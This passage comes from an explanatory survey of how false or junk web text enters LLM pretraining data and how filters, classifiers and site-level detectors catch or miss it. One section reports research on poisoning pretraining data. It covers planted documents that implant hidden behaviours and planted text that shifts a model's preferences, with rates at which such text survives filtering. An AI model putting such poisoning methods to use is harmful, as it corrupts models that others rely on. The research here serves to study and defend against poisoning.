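Frequency had a strong effect when errors were consistent. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. When errors were random, the correct solution had a larger share than copying frequencies would give. With four random errors for every correct solution, its share was 36% rather than 20%.

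Results from mathematics may overstate how much models favor truth in other subjects. A model can practice the rules behind a correct solution on thousands of other problems, but it can't use a rule to work out when a bridge opened. Krestnikov also tested Wikipedia paragraphs in which names were replaced consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan", and the models again showed no preference for the original. With random replacements, there were too many possible errors to measure the models' preference properly. The advantage of truth over scattered errors is therefore fairly well supported for small models doing mathematics, but still uncertain for ordinary facts.

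### What a false claim leaves behind

A wrong date is easy to check, but a false story can persist after its details are forgotten. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for various offenses, and had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training a Qwen3.5 model on these posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They trained other copies on corrected posts or on unrelated text. They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using twelve prompts, ten of which didn't mention arson.

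| Training text | Answers that claimed arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Unrelated text | 1 of 36 |

The results varied a lot between the three runs with false posts, from 2 answers in 12 to 8 in 12. Models still claimed arson arrests after they stopped giving the inflated figure of 183, and they also did so when the training posts used the correct figure of 24 with the misleading wording. A filter that only checked numbers against an official source would have passed the posts with the correct figure.

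In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught eight models false capital cities by repeating each one 1,000 times. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. Each model then answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed program used the answers to choose the capital from eight cards. After the false training, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often, but total accuracy fell by up to 26 points because confused answers often led to a city that was neither the true nor the false capital.

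The reverse also happened. Some models still ranked the true capital first when asked directly, but made more wrong choices in the game. These errors barely showed up on general benchmarks. On MMLU, a model trained on false capitals scored only 0.31 points below one trained the same way on true capitals, and that difference could be chance.

These experiments used false text at a far higher concentration than one content farm could produce in a web crawl. They show what a model can absorb, but they are much weaker evidence of how often pretraining on ordinary web pages has this effect.

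### Evidence from deliberate contamination

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a few hundred deliberately planted documents could implant a hidden behavior in a model, regardless of its size. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary facts. A hidden behavior usually depends on an unusual phrase that appears only in the planted documents, so no other pages contradict them, whereas a false date for a well-known bridge is contradicted by every page that gives the right one.

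Graf and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary misinformation by planting text that favored one company over a rival. This text made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and clearly shifted the models' preferences. Later instruction tuning removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 709 million. The largest model tested had 1.3 billion parameters, so the result for today's much larger models is unknown.

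Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to plant text on a random web page would have about a 0.13% chance of getting it into a training collection. The filters kept 5.5% of the planted text that survived extraction and 7.2% of the ordinary text it had replaced, a difference that Graf and colleagues didn't consider significant. When a language model rewrote the pages to improve their style, as some dataset builders now have it do, about two thirds of the planted claims survived.

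## Filtering pages by their text

Filters like those Graf and colleagues tested mostly classify pages by their words. Search researchers were using the same approach against spam twenty years ago.

### Text features that give spam away

In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) read a random sample of 17,168 English pages that Microsoft's search engine had crawled in August 2004. They labeled 2,364 of the pages (13.8%) as spam, then looked for features that a program could measure and that differed between spam and other pages.

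The best single feature was how much a page compressed. A program such as gzip replaces repeated text with a short reference to an earlier copy, so a page that repeats the same search terms shrinks a lot. A typical page shrank to about half its size, and 70% of the sampled pages that shrank to a quarter or less were spam. Long words were another clue, because some spammers ran words together, as in "freepictures", to match searches typed without spaces. Every sampled page with an average word length of ten letters was spam.

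Ntoulas and colleagues also measured how common a page's word sequences were. If a page contains k runs of three words, and P(run) is the share of all three-word runs in the crawl that match a given run, the page's score is

−(1/k) Σ log P(run)

Spam was more frequent at both ends of the scale. Pages with very low scores probably contained repetitive text, and pages with very high scores probably contained random words. Fluent text scores in the middle, as most ordinary pages do.

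None of these features worked well alone. Compression caught 27.9% of the spam, and the published figures imply that more than a third of the pages it flagged were legitimate. Decision trees that used all the features caught 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 other pages. Nearly the same features did much worse when Castillo and colleagues tried them on British websites crawled in 2006.

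Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010), in *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, used a cruder method on a much larger collection. ClueWeb09 is a research crawl from early 2009 with about 500 million English pages. Their program read the start of each page as a string of characters and listed every run of four, so "candle" gives "cand", "andl" and "ndle". Each run has a weight w, and a page's score is the sum of the weights of the runs it contains:

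score = Σ w(run) ≈ log [P(spam) / P(not spam)]

All the weights start at zero. For each labeled example, the program converts the current score into a probability p that the page is spam. If the page is spam, the program adds 0.002 × (1 − p) to the weight of every run on the page. Otherwise, it subtracts 0.002 × p from those weights. One pass through the examples was enough, and scoring the 500 million pages took 48 hours on an ordinary PC.

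The labels also took little work. Cormack and colleagues spent two hours and twenty minutes labeling 756 search results by hand, 81% of which were spam. They made another set of examples without reading any pages, by searching for 1,000 popular queries and counting the first ten results for each as spam, on the theory that spammers target popular searches. A filter that combined three such sets scored a spam page above a non-spam page about 95% of the time.

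They then applied the scores to results that research groups had submitted to a search competition, and nearly every submission improved. With one basic search method, only 8% of the first ten results had been relevant, the worst figure in the competition. After the researchers discarded the 70% of pages with the highest spam scores, the figure rose to 44%, better than any unfiltered submission.

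A dataset builder who discarded 70% of the pages would lose many facts that appear on only one or two pages. Cormack and colleagues also counted any junk page as spam, deceptive or not, so their results don't show how well such a filter would identify content farms.

### Rules for training data

Dataset builders use rules that are simpler versions of these features. Many come from Gopher, an early DeepMind language model. A repetition rule splits a page into lines, paragraphs and short runs of words, and drops the page if too many of them are duplicates. Ntoulas and colleagues used compression for roughly the same purpose. Mohri and colleagues tested a version of the repetition rule alone on a sample of Common Crawl, and it left 45.3% of the tokens. The rule that requires two occurrences of common English words left 50.4%, and much of what it removed must have been in other languages.

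Other rules limit a page's length and average word length, or require most words to contain a letter. When Penedo and colleagues tried C4's rules separately, the one that keeps only lines ending in punctuation gave the largest gain on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. They considered more than fifty rules for FineWeb and added a few, which measure punctuation, duplicated lines and short lines.

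One invented page about candle wax lists forty search phrases, each on its own line, starting with "how to get wax out of cotton", and repeats the list ten times. A second invented page is a fluent article by a language model that gives the wrong melting point for wax.

| Rule | Keyword-stuffed page | Fluent machine-written page |
|---|---|---|
| Length of page and words | Passes | Passes |
| Two common English words | Passes, since the first phrase contains "to" and "of" | Passes |
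| Repetition | Fails, since nine tenths of the lines are copies | Passes |
| Punctuation at the ends of lines | Fails, since no line has any | Passes |

*MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes building a quality classifier for a Turkish language model's training data because filtering rules did not remove fluent pages like the second one. These pages contained gambling, advertising and search-optimization text that was grammatical but worthless.

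### How a quality classifier works

Most builders use fastText, a program that is fast enough for billions of pages. It represents every word, and in some versions every pair of neighboring words, as a list of numbers called a vector. To score a page, it averages the vectors and turns the average into a probability that the page belongs with the good examples:

P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = u · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n

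Here v₁ to vₙ are the vectors for the n words and word pairs on the page, and u is a vector that determines how much each word or pair raises or lowers the score. Training adjusts all the vectors so that the good examples get high probabilities and the bad examples get low ones.

Such a classifier can't check facts because it averages over all the words and word pairs in a page. A 600-word article has about 1,200 of these. Changing the year a bridge opened from 1932 to 1931 affects three of them, and nothing in the training examples would make the classifier score "1931" lower than "1932".

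In *DataComp-LM*, the report on the DCLM collection, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) described the version that later builders have copied most. They trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half labeled good and half bad. The good ones came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of synthetic instructions and answers for training chatbots, and from popular answers on the ELI5 forum. The bad ones were a random sample of web text that had passed the RefinedWeb rules, so they must have included many excellent pages.

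Li and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages. This cutoff is relative, so reapplying it to a worse crawl would still keep 10% of the pages. To choose the examples and the cutoff, they trained models with 7 billion parameters on each version of the data. CORE is their average over 22 tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0, whereas guessing on MMLU scores about 25%.

| Good examples | Share of pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
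|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia alone | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Pages linked from Reddit alone | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The choice of good examples mattered more than the cutoff. A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, which has no quality classifier, scored 36.9 on CORE, so selecting pages that resembled Wikipedia seems to have been slightly worse than using no classifier. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality had limited value for picking training text. They couldn't repeat enough runs to measure how much of a difference might be luck, but 3.5 points is a large difference in an average of 22 tests.

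### What counts as a good example

FineWeb-Edu's classifier instead scores pages for educational value, based on training with a language model's ratings of sample pages. The resulting collection has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues report large gains on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

In Li and colleagues' comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 280 billion tokens scored 50.8% on MMLU with DCLM and 37.3% with FineWeb-Edu. The gap may not come from filtering alone, because the two collections also differ in how their builders extracted and deduplicated the text. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) gives a fairer test of the selection methods, because it applied each one to the same pool of RefinedWeb pages and kept a tenth of the pool. Its models had 1 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens.

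| Method | What it counts as good | Average on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Anything | 28.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Text with educational value | 31.1% |
| DCLM | Text like chatbot answers and ELI5 | 31.2% |
| PreSelect | Text on which a model's loss best predicts its benchmark scores | 33.4% |

With the same starting pool, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM tied overall. FineWeb-Edu did better on elementary science questions (48.3% versus 45.2%), and DCLM did better at predicting the last word of a story passage (22.2% versus 18.2%). Much of DCLM's lead in the other comparison may therefore have come from the rest of its pipeline or appear only in larger models.

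*Predictive Data Selection* introduced PreSelect, which beat both. Its largest source was Wikipedia, and the next three were a fan fiction site and two archives of erotic stories. These sites contain long stretches of connected prose, which may be why they help on benchmarks. A classifier can evidently improve a model by choosing text that is unreliable as a source of facts.

Later recipes have mostly reused or combined these ideas. Li and colleagues list Nemotron-CC among the projects that built on DCLM's benchmark or methods. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes using DCLM's classifier with a second one, whose good examples were synthetic text and pages that a language model had rated as educational. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) also reports using OpenHermes and ELI5 as good examples, and then trying a version that used the highest-scoring pages in the collection itself.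 The Olmo 3 team used good examples much like DCLM's.

Classifiers are harder to build in languages with fewer ready-made examples. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes three classifiers for Arabic. On one set of human-labeled pages, two of the classifiers had high accuracy but an F-measure of zero, because they identified none of the good pages. A classifier can miss every good page and still have high accuracy if nearly all the test pages are bad.

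The *MoganBert-TR* team needed several attempts to build a filter for Turkish text. They had a language model score about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5, but a fastText classifier trained on those scores was right only about 54% of the time. A larger classifier trained on the scores matched them exactly 70.7% of the time and came within one point 93.9% of the time, but it could process only about 97 documents a second. The team therefore used its decisions on 480,000 documents to train another fastText classifier to decide only whether to keep or discard a document. This classifier was about 90 times as fast as the larger one and agreed with it on 94.4% of new documents. That figure measures agreement with a classifier that was itself trained on the language model's scores, so any bias the language model had toward certain kinds of text could carry over to the final filter.

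### Nonsense that passes

Some website owners set traps for AI crawlers. A trap responds to every request with generated text and links to more generated pages, so a crawler can keep following links indefinitely. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such pages in Common Crawl and tested whether standard filters would remove them.

One trap, Nepenthes, generates its text with a Markov chain, which picks each word from those that followed the previous few words in some source text. Neighboring words fit together, but the passage as a whole has no meaning. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 495 different pages from one Nepenthes site. Zhang and colleagues ran these pages through reconstructions of three pipelines, along with several other kinds of text, including the output of a service that feeds crawlers fluent technical writing with deliberate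 errors.

| Text tested by Zhang and colleagues | Kept by FineWeb's pipeline | Kept by C4's | Kept by DCLM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived pages from the trap | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Random pages from 2026 crawls | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Technical writing with deliberate errors | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

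FineWeb's pipeline did fairly well against the trap. Only 28.1% of the random pages were in English, so it kept about 31% of the English ones, roughly ten times the rate for the nonsense. DCLM's pipeline did much worse, keeping the nonsense about five times as often as pages that were already in FineWeb. The reason isn't obvious. The rates for real pages are based on small numbers (1.2% of 2,000 pages is 24), but the gap is too large to be chance.

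Nonsense from the trap has also reached a published collection. Zhang and colleagues searched two of the crawls behind FineWeb. These crawls had captured 36 of the trap's pages, and one of those pages was in the released data, about the number expected at a survival rate of 3.0%. Part of it reads "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". FineWeb's language filter had scored the page 0.985 for English, above the 0.65 needed to pass. The filter was right that the page is in English, since it consists of English words in mostly English order, but it doesn't check whether the text makes sense.

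One nonsense page among hundreds of millions is harmless, but the deliberate errors are more worrying because they come in text that makes sense. Three researchers checked 158 of these documents by hand and found that 69.6% contained at least one mistake, such as an invented fact or faulty logic. FineWeb's pipeline kept such text more than 40 times as often as genuine technical documentation. Most of the removals came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, which genuine documentation fails even more often because of its numbers and symbols.

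Page layout mattered just as much. When the researchers put a text generator's output into pages with different formats, the share that survived FineWeb's pipeline ranged from 0% to 91.9%. They didn't train any models on the pages, so the study didn't measure how the surviving pages would affect a model.

### Whether classifiers favor machine-written text

Quality classifiers may prefer the style of chatbots. The good examples used to train DCLM's classifier include OpenHermes, which is machine-written. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the good examples are mostly instructions, questions and answers, with little that resembles an encyclopedia or a book. A how-to article written by a chatbot has much the same style as these examples.

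Because fastText adds up the effects of separate words, researchers can list the words that matter most. According to *Predictive Data Selection*, the words that raise a page's DCLM score most include "Why", "Answer:", "Additionally,", "assistant." and "AI". Those that lower it include "Comment", "Posted" and "2012". PreSelect's classifier penalizes "By:", "Published:" and "Updated:". Words that introduce an author or a date therefore count slightly against a page. One such word has little effect on a long article, but a short news item with a byline, a date and a comment section could score noticeably lower.

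*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) raises a similar suspicion, based on pages that a DCLM-style classifier scored oddly. It suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality, since news appears among the bad examples and hardly at all among the good ones. Yet the highest-scoring page was a one-sentence news item about a fashion label that had set aside $10,000 for medical supplies, so the classifier's score for any one page is evidently hard to predict.

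Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They ran DCLM's classifier on the text with deliberate errors, without applying the earlier rules first. It scored 42.6% of that text above the cutoff, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. A FineWeb-Edu classifier also gave the erroneous text a slightly higher average score than pages from FineWeb (1.21 versus 1.14). The erroneous text was also easier for a language model to predict, so a filter that keeps predictable text would have been more likely to keep it.

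These results are consistent with the suspicion but don't prove it. The erroneous text was mostly technical documentation, so the classifiers may have responded to the subject or the explanatory tone. A proper test would compare human-written articles with model-written ones on the same topics and in the same format, which none of these studies did.

### The case against filtering

Mohri and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, it is better not to filter at all. Filters remove data, and the largest models need a lot of it. DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens are fewer than the usual rule for efficient training recommends for a trillion-parameter model. Even bad pages contain some information, and a large enough model may be able to learn from good text without interference from junk. On this view, filters help only because today's models are too small, or trained too briefly, to do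 so.

To test the argument, they measured the best result that a dataset D allows, however much computing it takes:

L*(D) = the lowest loss on held-out text over all model sizes M and training lengths N

One study took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. Three were each made with a single filter (for English, repetition or common words), one with all the RefinedWeb rules, and one with DCLM's full pipeline. The study then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the data as often as it helped.

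With a 15-million-parameter model, four of the five filtered versions gave better results than the raw sample, and further training seemed unlikely to change that. With 330 million parameters or more, the raw sample eventually gave better results than all five. DCLM's pipeline had left only about 14 million tokens, which might have been an unfair disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM text, and the raw sample still did better.

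They also added junk to the training data, either random strings of letters or real web pages with their words shuffled. The junk made small models worse, but it did less harm to larger ones. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of the shuffled sets than without them, probably because a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris".

A simple mathematical model gives the same pattern. Suppose that the data mixes several tasks, some useful and some junk, and that the model can store r independent patterns. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is

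σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

A small model leaves out some patterns, and strong junk patterns can displace weaker useful ones. Once r is large enough for the model to hold every pattern, the junk does no harm.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. With larger samples, models needed far more training before the raw text did better. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample but ten passes through the 10-billion-token one. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens of the DCLM pool, they estimate that the raw text would overtake the RefinedWeb version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ or so that they give for the largest training runs. They made this projection only for the RefinedWeb rules, not for DCLM's.

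The experiments are good evidence that standard filters throw away useful text and that builders with larger budgets should filter less. They are much weaker evidence that content farms are harmless. A sample of 670 million tokens is about 1/358,000 of the pool, so a farm with 358,000 nearly identical pages would contribute about one page to the sample, while a model trained on the full pool would be trained on all of them. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that their samples contain fewer duplicates than the full pool, though they don't expect this to change their conclusions. The pool also ends before 2023, and they say it is unclear whether the growth of AI text will be harmful.

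Their mathematical model also assumes that good and junk inputs never overlap, so a program could separate them perfectly. That suits random letters, but no program can perfectly separate false articles from the true ones they resemble. Mohri and colleagues themselves expect a model that trains on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital.

To find out how common such text is, they searched Common Crawl for pages about exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge them. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1. This is encouraging for textbook subjects such as astronomy, but content farms have little reason to cover astronomy because few advertisers pay for clicks on it. The check didn't include topics that content farms choose, such as household tips, where there may be far fewer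 careful pages to outnumber the mistaken ones.

They also worked out when a filter helps with false text. Let q be the share of relevant pages that give the right answer, a the share of right pages that the filter keeps, and b the share of wrong pages that it keeps. If the model matches the frequencies in its data, the probability of the right answer after filtering is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

This is higher than q only if a is greater than b. A filter that scores only style keeps equally fluent right and wrong pages at the same rate, so it leaves the probability at q. It could even lower it. Suppose 90% of the pages on some question are right, and the filter keeps 11.2% of the right pages and 42.6% of the wrong ones, the rates at which DCLM's classifier accepted real English pages and text with deliberate errors. The probability of the right answer would fall from 90% to 70%. Real farm pages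 probably wouldn't score that well, but the example shows that not filtering can be better than filtering by style, even for a builder who cares only about facts.

### Training on junk alone

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict Mohri and colleagues. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, they gave four finished chatbots further training on posts from Twitter (now X) and found that junk posts made the chatbots worse at reasoning and at using long documents.

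The researchers defined junk in two ways. In the first, junk posts were short and very popular, and the comparison posts were long and had no likes, replies or shares. In the second, GPT-4o mini sorted posts by their content, marking clickbait and exaggerated claims as junk. Its labels matched those of human judges 76% of the time. The researchers mixed junk and comparison posts in different proportions, trained each chatbot on about 1.2 million tokens of the mixture, and then briefly retrained it to follow instructions. The table gives the scores of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on difficult science questions that it answered step by step. The model scored 77.2% before any of this training.

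| Share of junk in the posts | Junk means short and popular | Junk means poor content |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

When junk meant short and popular posts, scores on this test fell steadily as the share of junk rose. Errors in reasoning often came from skipped steps, which makes sense for a model just trained on very short texts. When junk meant poor content such as clickbait, scores fell only when the training text was all junk, and mixing in as little as a fifth of better posts left no visible effect. More instruction training and more training on clean text repaired only part of the damage.

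The two studies introduced junk at different stages of training. Mohri and colleagues mixed junk with good text from the start and trained until the model had learned what it could from both. Xing and colleagues gave a finished model a last stage of training on text that was partly or wholly junk, and the most recent training text tends to have a large effect on how a model behaves. Xing and colleagues say their results may not apply to other kinds of junk. A content farm's article on candle wax is long, orderly and rarely popular, so by their first definition it would resemble the comparison posts more than the junk.

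## Filtering by site

A text filter has little reason to reject a fluent article about candle wax. If the same site also had 8,000 articles on eggs, mortgages and tattoos, all in the same voice, a reader who browsed it would soon suspect a content farm. Judging sites also takes fewer decisions than judging pages, because Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl averaged about 53 pages per host. But a wrong decision about a site affects all of its pages.

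### How much a site reveals about its pages

In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff, a researcher at Common Crawl, scored 3.01 million pages from 532,628 hosts with ten classifiers, including DCLM's and a version of FineWeb-Edu's. For each classifier, Ostendorff calculated how much of the variation in scores lay between hosts:

share = variance between hosts / (variance between hosts + variance within hosts)

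Differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in page scores, and differences between pages on the same host accounted for the rest.

A few pages are enough for a rough estimate of a host's average score. If the share is s and a crawler samples m pages per host, the proportion of the variation in sample averages that reflects real differences between hosts is

ms / (1 + (m − 1)s)

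With s = 0.5, this is 0.5 for one page, 0.75 for three and 0.94 for fifteen.

Ostendorff used this to simulate better crawls. Suppose a crawler can fetch 400 pages from two large hosts, and 60% of the pages on one are good but only 5% on the other. Fetching 200 from each gives 130 good pages. If the crawler instead samples three from each and takes the rest from the better host, it gets about 238, provided that the samples correctly identify that host. In the simulations, this method collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. The advantage was largest for small crawl budgets and fell to 1.7 times for larger ones, because a crawler that can fetch nearly every page gains less from choosing between hosts.

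Harmonic centrality, the link score that guides Common Crawl, was much less useful. When the crawl was limited to 10% of the pages, starting with the highest-scoring hosts collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many good pages as a random order, depending on the classifier. An ideal order would have collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many as a random one.

Language makes the centrality result harder to interpret. DCLM's classifier learned from English examples, yet it gave the typical non-English host a score of 0.29 and the typical English host 0.0005. Its scores had a slightly negative correlation with centrality across all hosts (−0.083), but a slightly positive one among English hosts (+0.064) and just above zero among non-English hosts. The overall correlation is negative because English hosts score lower but tend to be better connected, so a crawler that starts with well-connected hosts misses the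 non-English pages that the classifier overrates. DCLM's own pipeline removes non-English text, so these inflated scores wouldn't affect its collection. Language can't fully explain centrality's weak results, however, because the correlations within English were also small, between 0.06 and 0.24.

The gain from sampling has only been shown in simulation. Ostendorff reused pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and did not run a live crawl or train a language model. The simulation also measured quality by a text classifier's scores, so if three pages from a content farm with fluent text scored well, the crawler would fetch thousands more from that site.

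### Finding sites that consist mostly of machine text

*DeGenTWeb* looks for sites whose prose comes mostly from language models. It uses Binoculars, an AI detector that often makes mistakes on single pages. Its main idea is to choose pages that suit the detector and combine their scores across each site.

The program extracts each page's main text and keeps English pages with at least 200 tokens. It drops lists, menus and repetitive text using rules that dataset builders also use, and then drops pages that share more than half their text with others on the site. If at least 15 pages remain, it scores 15 of them and calculates every tenth percentile of the scores, from the 10th to the 90th. A simple linear classifier gives each of these nine numbers a weight and uses the total to decide whether to flag the site. A few pages on a human-written site may have machine-like scores, but they don't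 change the rest of the distribution much.

To test the method, the team used 10,000 sites from a 2014 crawl as examples of human-written sites. To make machine-written examples, they took 1,172 of those sites and replaced the main text of the sampled pages with text from eight language models. Choosing the right pages made a large difference.

| Pages that the *DeGenTWeb* team used | Human sites wrongly flagged | Machine-written sites missed |
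|---|---|---|
| Any English page | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| English pages with at least 200 tokens | 0.82% | 6.0% |
| Those that also pass the prose rules | 0.22% | 1.4% |
| Those that also have mostly unique text | 0.12% | 1.5% |

The program also missed 2.2% and 2.6% of the sites that the team made with two commercial website builders, so its overall miss rate was about 2%. One of its false alarms was htmlbible.com. The Bible appears so often in training data that its text is very predictable to language models, and Binoculars treats predictable text as a sign of machine writing.

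Checking more pages from a site helps less than it would if the detector's errors were independent. Binoculars alone recognized 87% of the pages on machine-written sites, so with independent errors, a majority vote over 15 pages would miss only about one such site in 4,500. The actual miss rate was far higher, probably in part because pages on the same site share a subject and an author, so the detector tends to get them all right or all wrong. Error rates fell little after the fifth page.

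The low rate of false alarms matters because most sites are still human-written. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 sites are machine-written, and a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the human-written sites. It flags 595 sites in total, and 95 of them, or 16%, are mistakes. A builder who saw only the 1% figure might expect just 1% of the flagged sites to be mistakes.

| Sites that are really machine-written | Flagged sites that are human, with 1% false alarms | Flagged sites that are human, with 0.12% false alarms |
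|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 11% |
| 5% | 16% | 2% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.5% |

*DeGenTWeb* flagged 20.9% of sites from crawls between January and July 2026. This figure seems to describe only the 2,839 sites that were new to the sample, because the team dated each site by its earliest sampled page. The share for the whole sample, which goes back to 2020, was 7.3%. The program could classify only 117,069 of the roughly 1.3 million sites that the team selected, because the rest didn't have 15 suitable pages. A dataset builder would need another method for those sites.

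The share among new sites peaked at 25.0% in the first half of 2025. The later fall probably reflects better language models more than a return to human writing. In September 2026, the team made 67 new sites with the website builder Wix, which had overhauled its software, and the program missed all of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3. Its 2% miss rate therefore applies to older models, and the 20.9% is a minimum.

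A better detector would fix this but cost far more. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a small test, half of them from the new Wix sites. The team estimates that using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

About 80% of the sites flagged in Common Crawl had a clear financial motive, but many belonged to plumbers, clinics and other real businesses. A shared advertising account can be better evidence of a farm than a financial motive. The team found 18 sites that sent their advertising income to the same account and together had more than 290,000 posts. Each site attributed all its articles to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. Account evidence doesn't depend on who or what wrote the text, so it can't be hidden by using a newer model. But the account numbers are in the page's code, so dataset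 builders have to collect them before extracting the text.

### A farm of 1.4 million Slovak pages

A much simpler site rule can be enough when a farm is large. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task, look for systematic defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which has 26,470,482 documents from 351,844 hosts. The instructions didn't name any specific defects. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, could count documents by host or date without limit but could read at most 300 of them. Each of its three runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84.

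The same farm appeared in all three runs. It had 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32% of the collection, on 2,851 subdomains of firebaseapp.com and web.app, which belong to Google's free hosting service. Its pages were long, so they contained 12.3% of all the words. Many subdomains had names like "akozbohatnut" ("how to get rich") followed by random letters. The pages mixed scraped fragments about finance, news and unrelated questions, and some switched language halfway through.

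The farm had passed every filter. FineWeb2's language identifier gave its pages an average score of 0.98, well above the 0.667 needed to count as Slovak. Deduplication had found essentially no near-copies, since every page combined its fragments differently. Šuppa and colleagues tried stricter settings, requiring a higher language score, almost no duplicates and agreement among three other language identifiers. Of the farm's pages, 86.6% still passed, compared with 52.0% of the rest of the collection, which would have raised the farm's share from 5.3% to about 8.6%.

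To check the agent's findings, a native speaker labeled 255 documents without seeing their addresses or knowing why the researchers had chosen them. A document counted as defective if it was junk or wasn't mainly Slovak. The speaker judged 14 of 19 farm pages defective, compared with 2 of 25 random pages. This is good evidence that the farm is much worse than the rest of the collection, but 19 pages are too few to estimate its defect rate precisely (the 95% range is 51% to 88%).

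The agent turned the finding into a rule that matches any host ending in .firebaseapp.com or .web.app. The rule serves as a test of future versions of the collection, and the test fails if more than about 6.4% of the documents match. All nine tests together check the 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds, without a language model. Classifying every document with the same model would cost between $12,309 and $90,456, depending on how the model is run. The tests are fast partly because they use labels that earlier programs computed for every document.

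The speaker's labels did not support one of the agent's seven findings. The agent had identified 73,835 pages on hosts starting with "slo." as a content farm of health articles machine-translated from Russian. Some were on domains with unrelated names, such as slo.andhramedicalcollegevizag.com, and their addresses contained Russian words in Latin letters. The speaker found only one of 14 pages defective, fewer than among the random pages. The researchers therefore marked the rule as unconfirmed but kept it in the test set.

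Despite this result, the agent may still have been right about where the pages came from. The labeling instructions accepted decent translations, and the speaker couldn't see the web addresses, which were the strongest evidence of a content farm. If so, the pages are fluent copies whose origin a reader can't detect from the text. Whether to remove them depends on whether a dataset builder wants readable Slovak or trustworthy sources.

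The agent was also unnecessary for finding the large farm. The researchers gave the same model 300 documents chosen by a simple rule, with no tools. With three of the four rules they tried, including random choice, the model found the farm. This is expected, since 300 random documents should include about 16 from the farm. Taking the documents with the lowest language scores worked best. It cost $1.03 and led to four filters that the human labels supported, compared with two or three for each agent run. The lead is narrow, and it appeared only after the researchers restored seven labels that they had lost. The agent did add an exact count of the affected documents and an explanation of why the filters had missed them.

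Listing the largest domains would probably also have exposed the farm. It used 2,851 hosts with about 494 documents each, but a count by domain would have shown more than a million documents under just two names.

### Blocklists

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language and removed entire sources that were unsafe or consisted of poor machine translations. It also used blocklists of domains linked to propaganda. For Russian, it sorted documents into 200 topics and deleted topics related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This topic filter goes well beyond filtering by site, because it also removes accurate Russian pages on those subjects.

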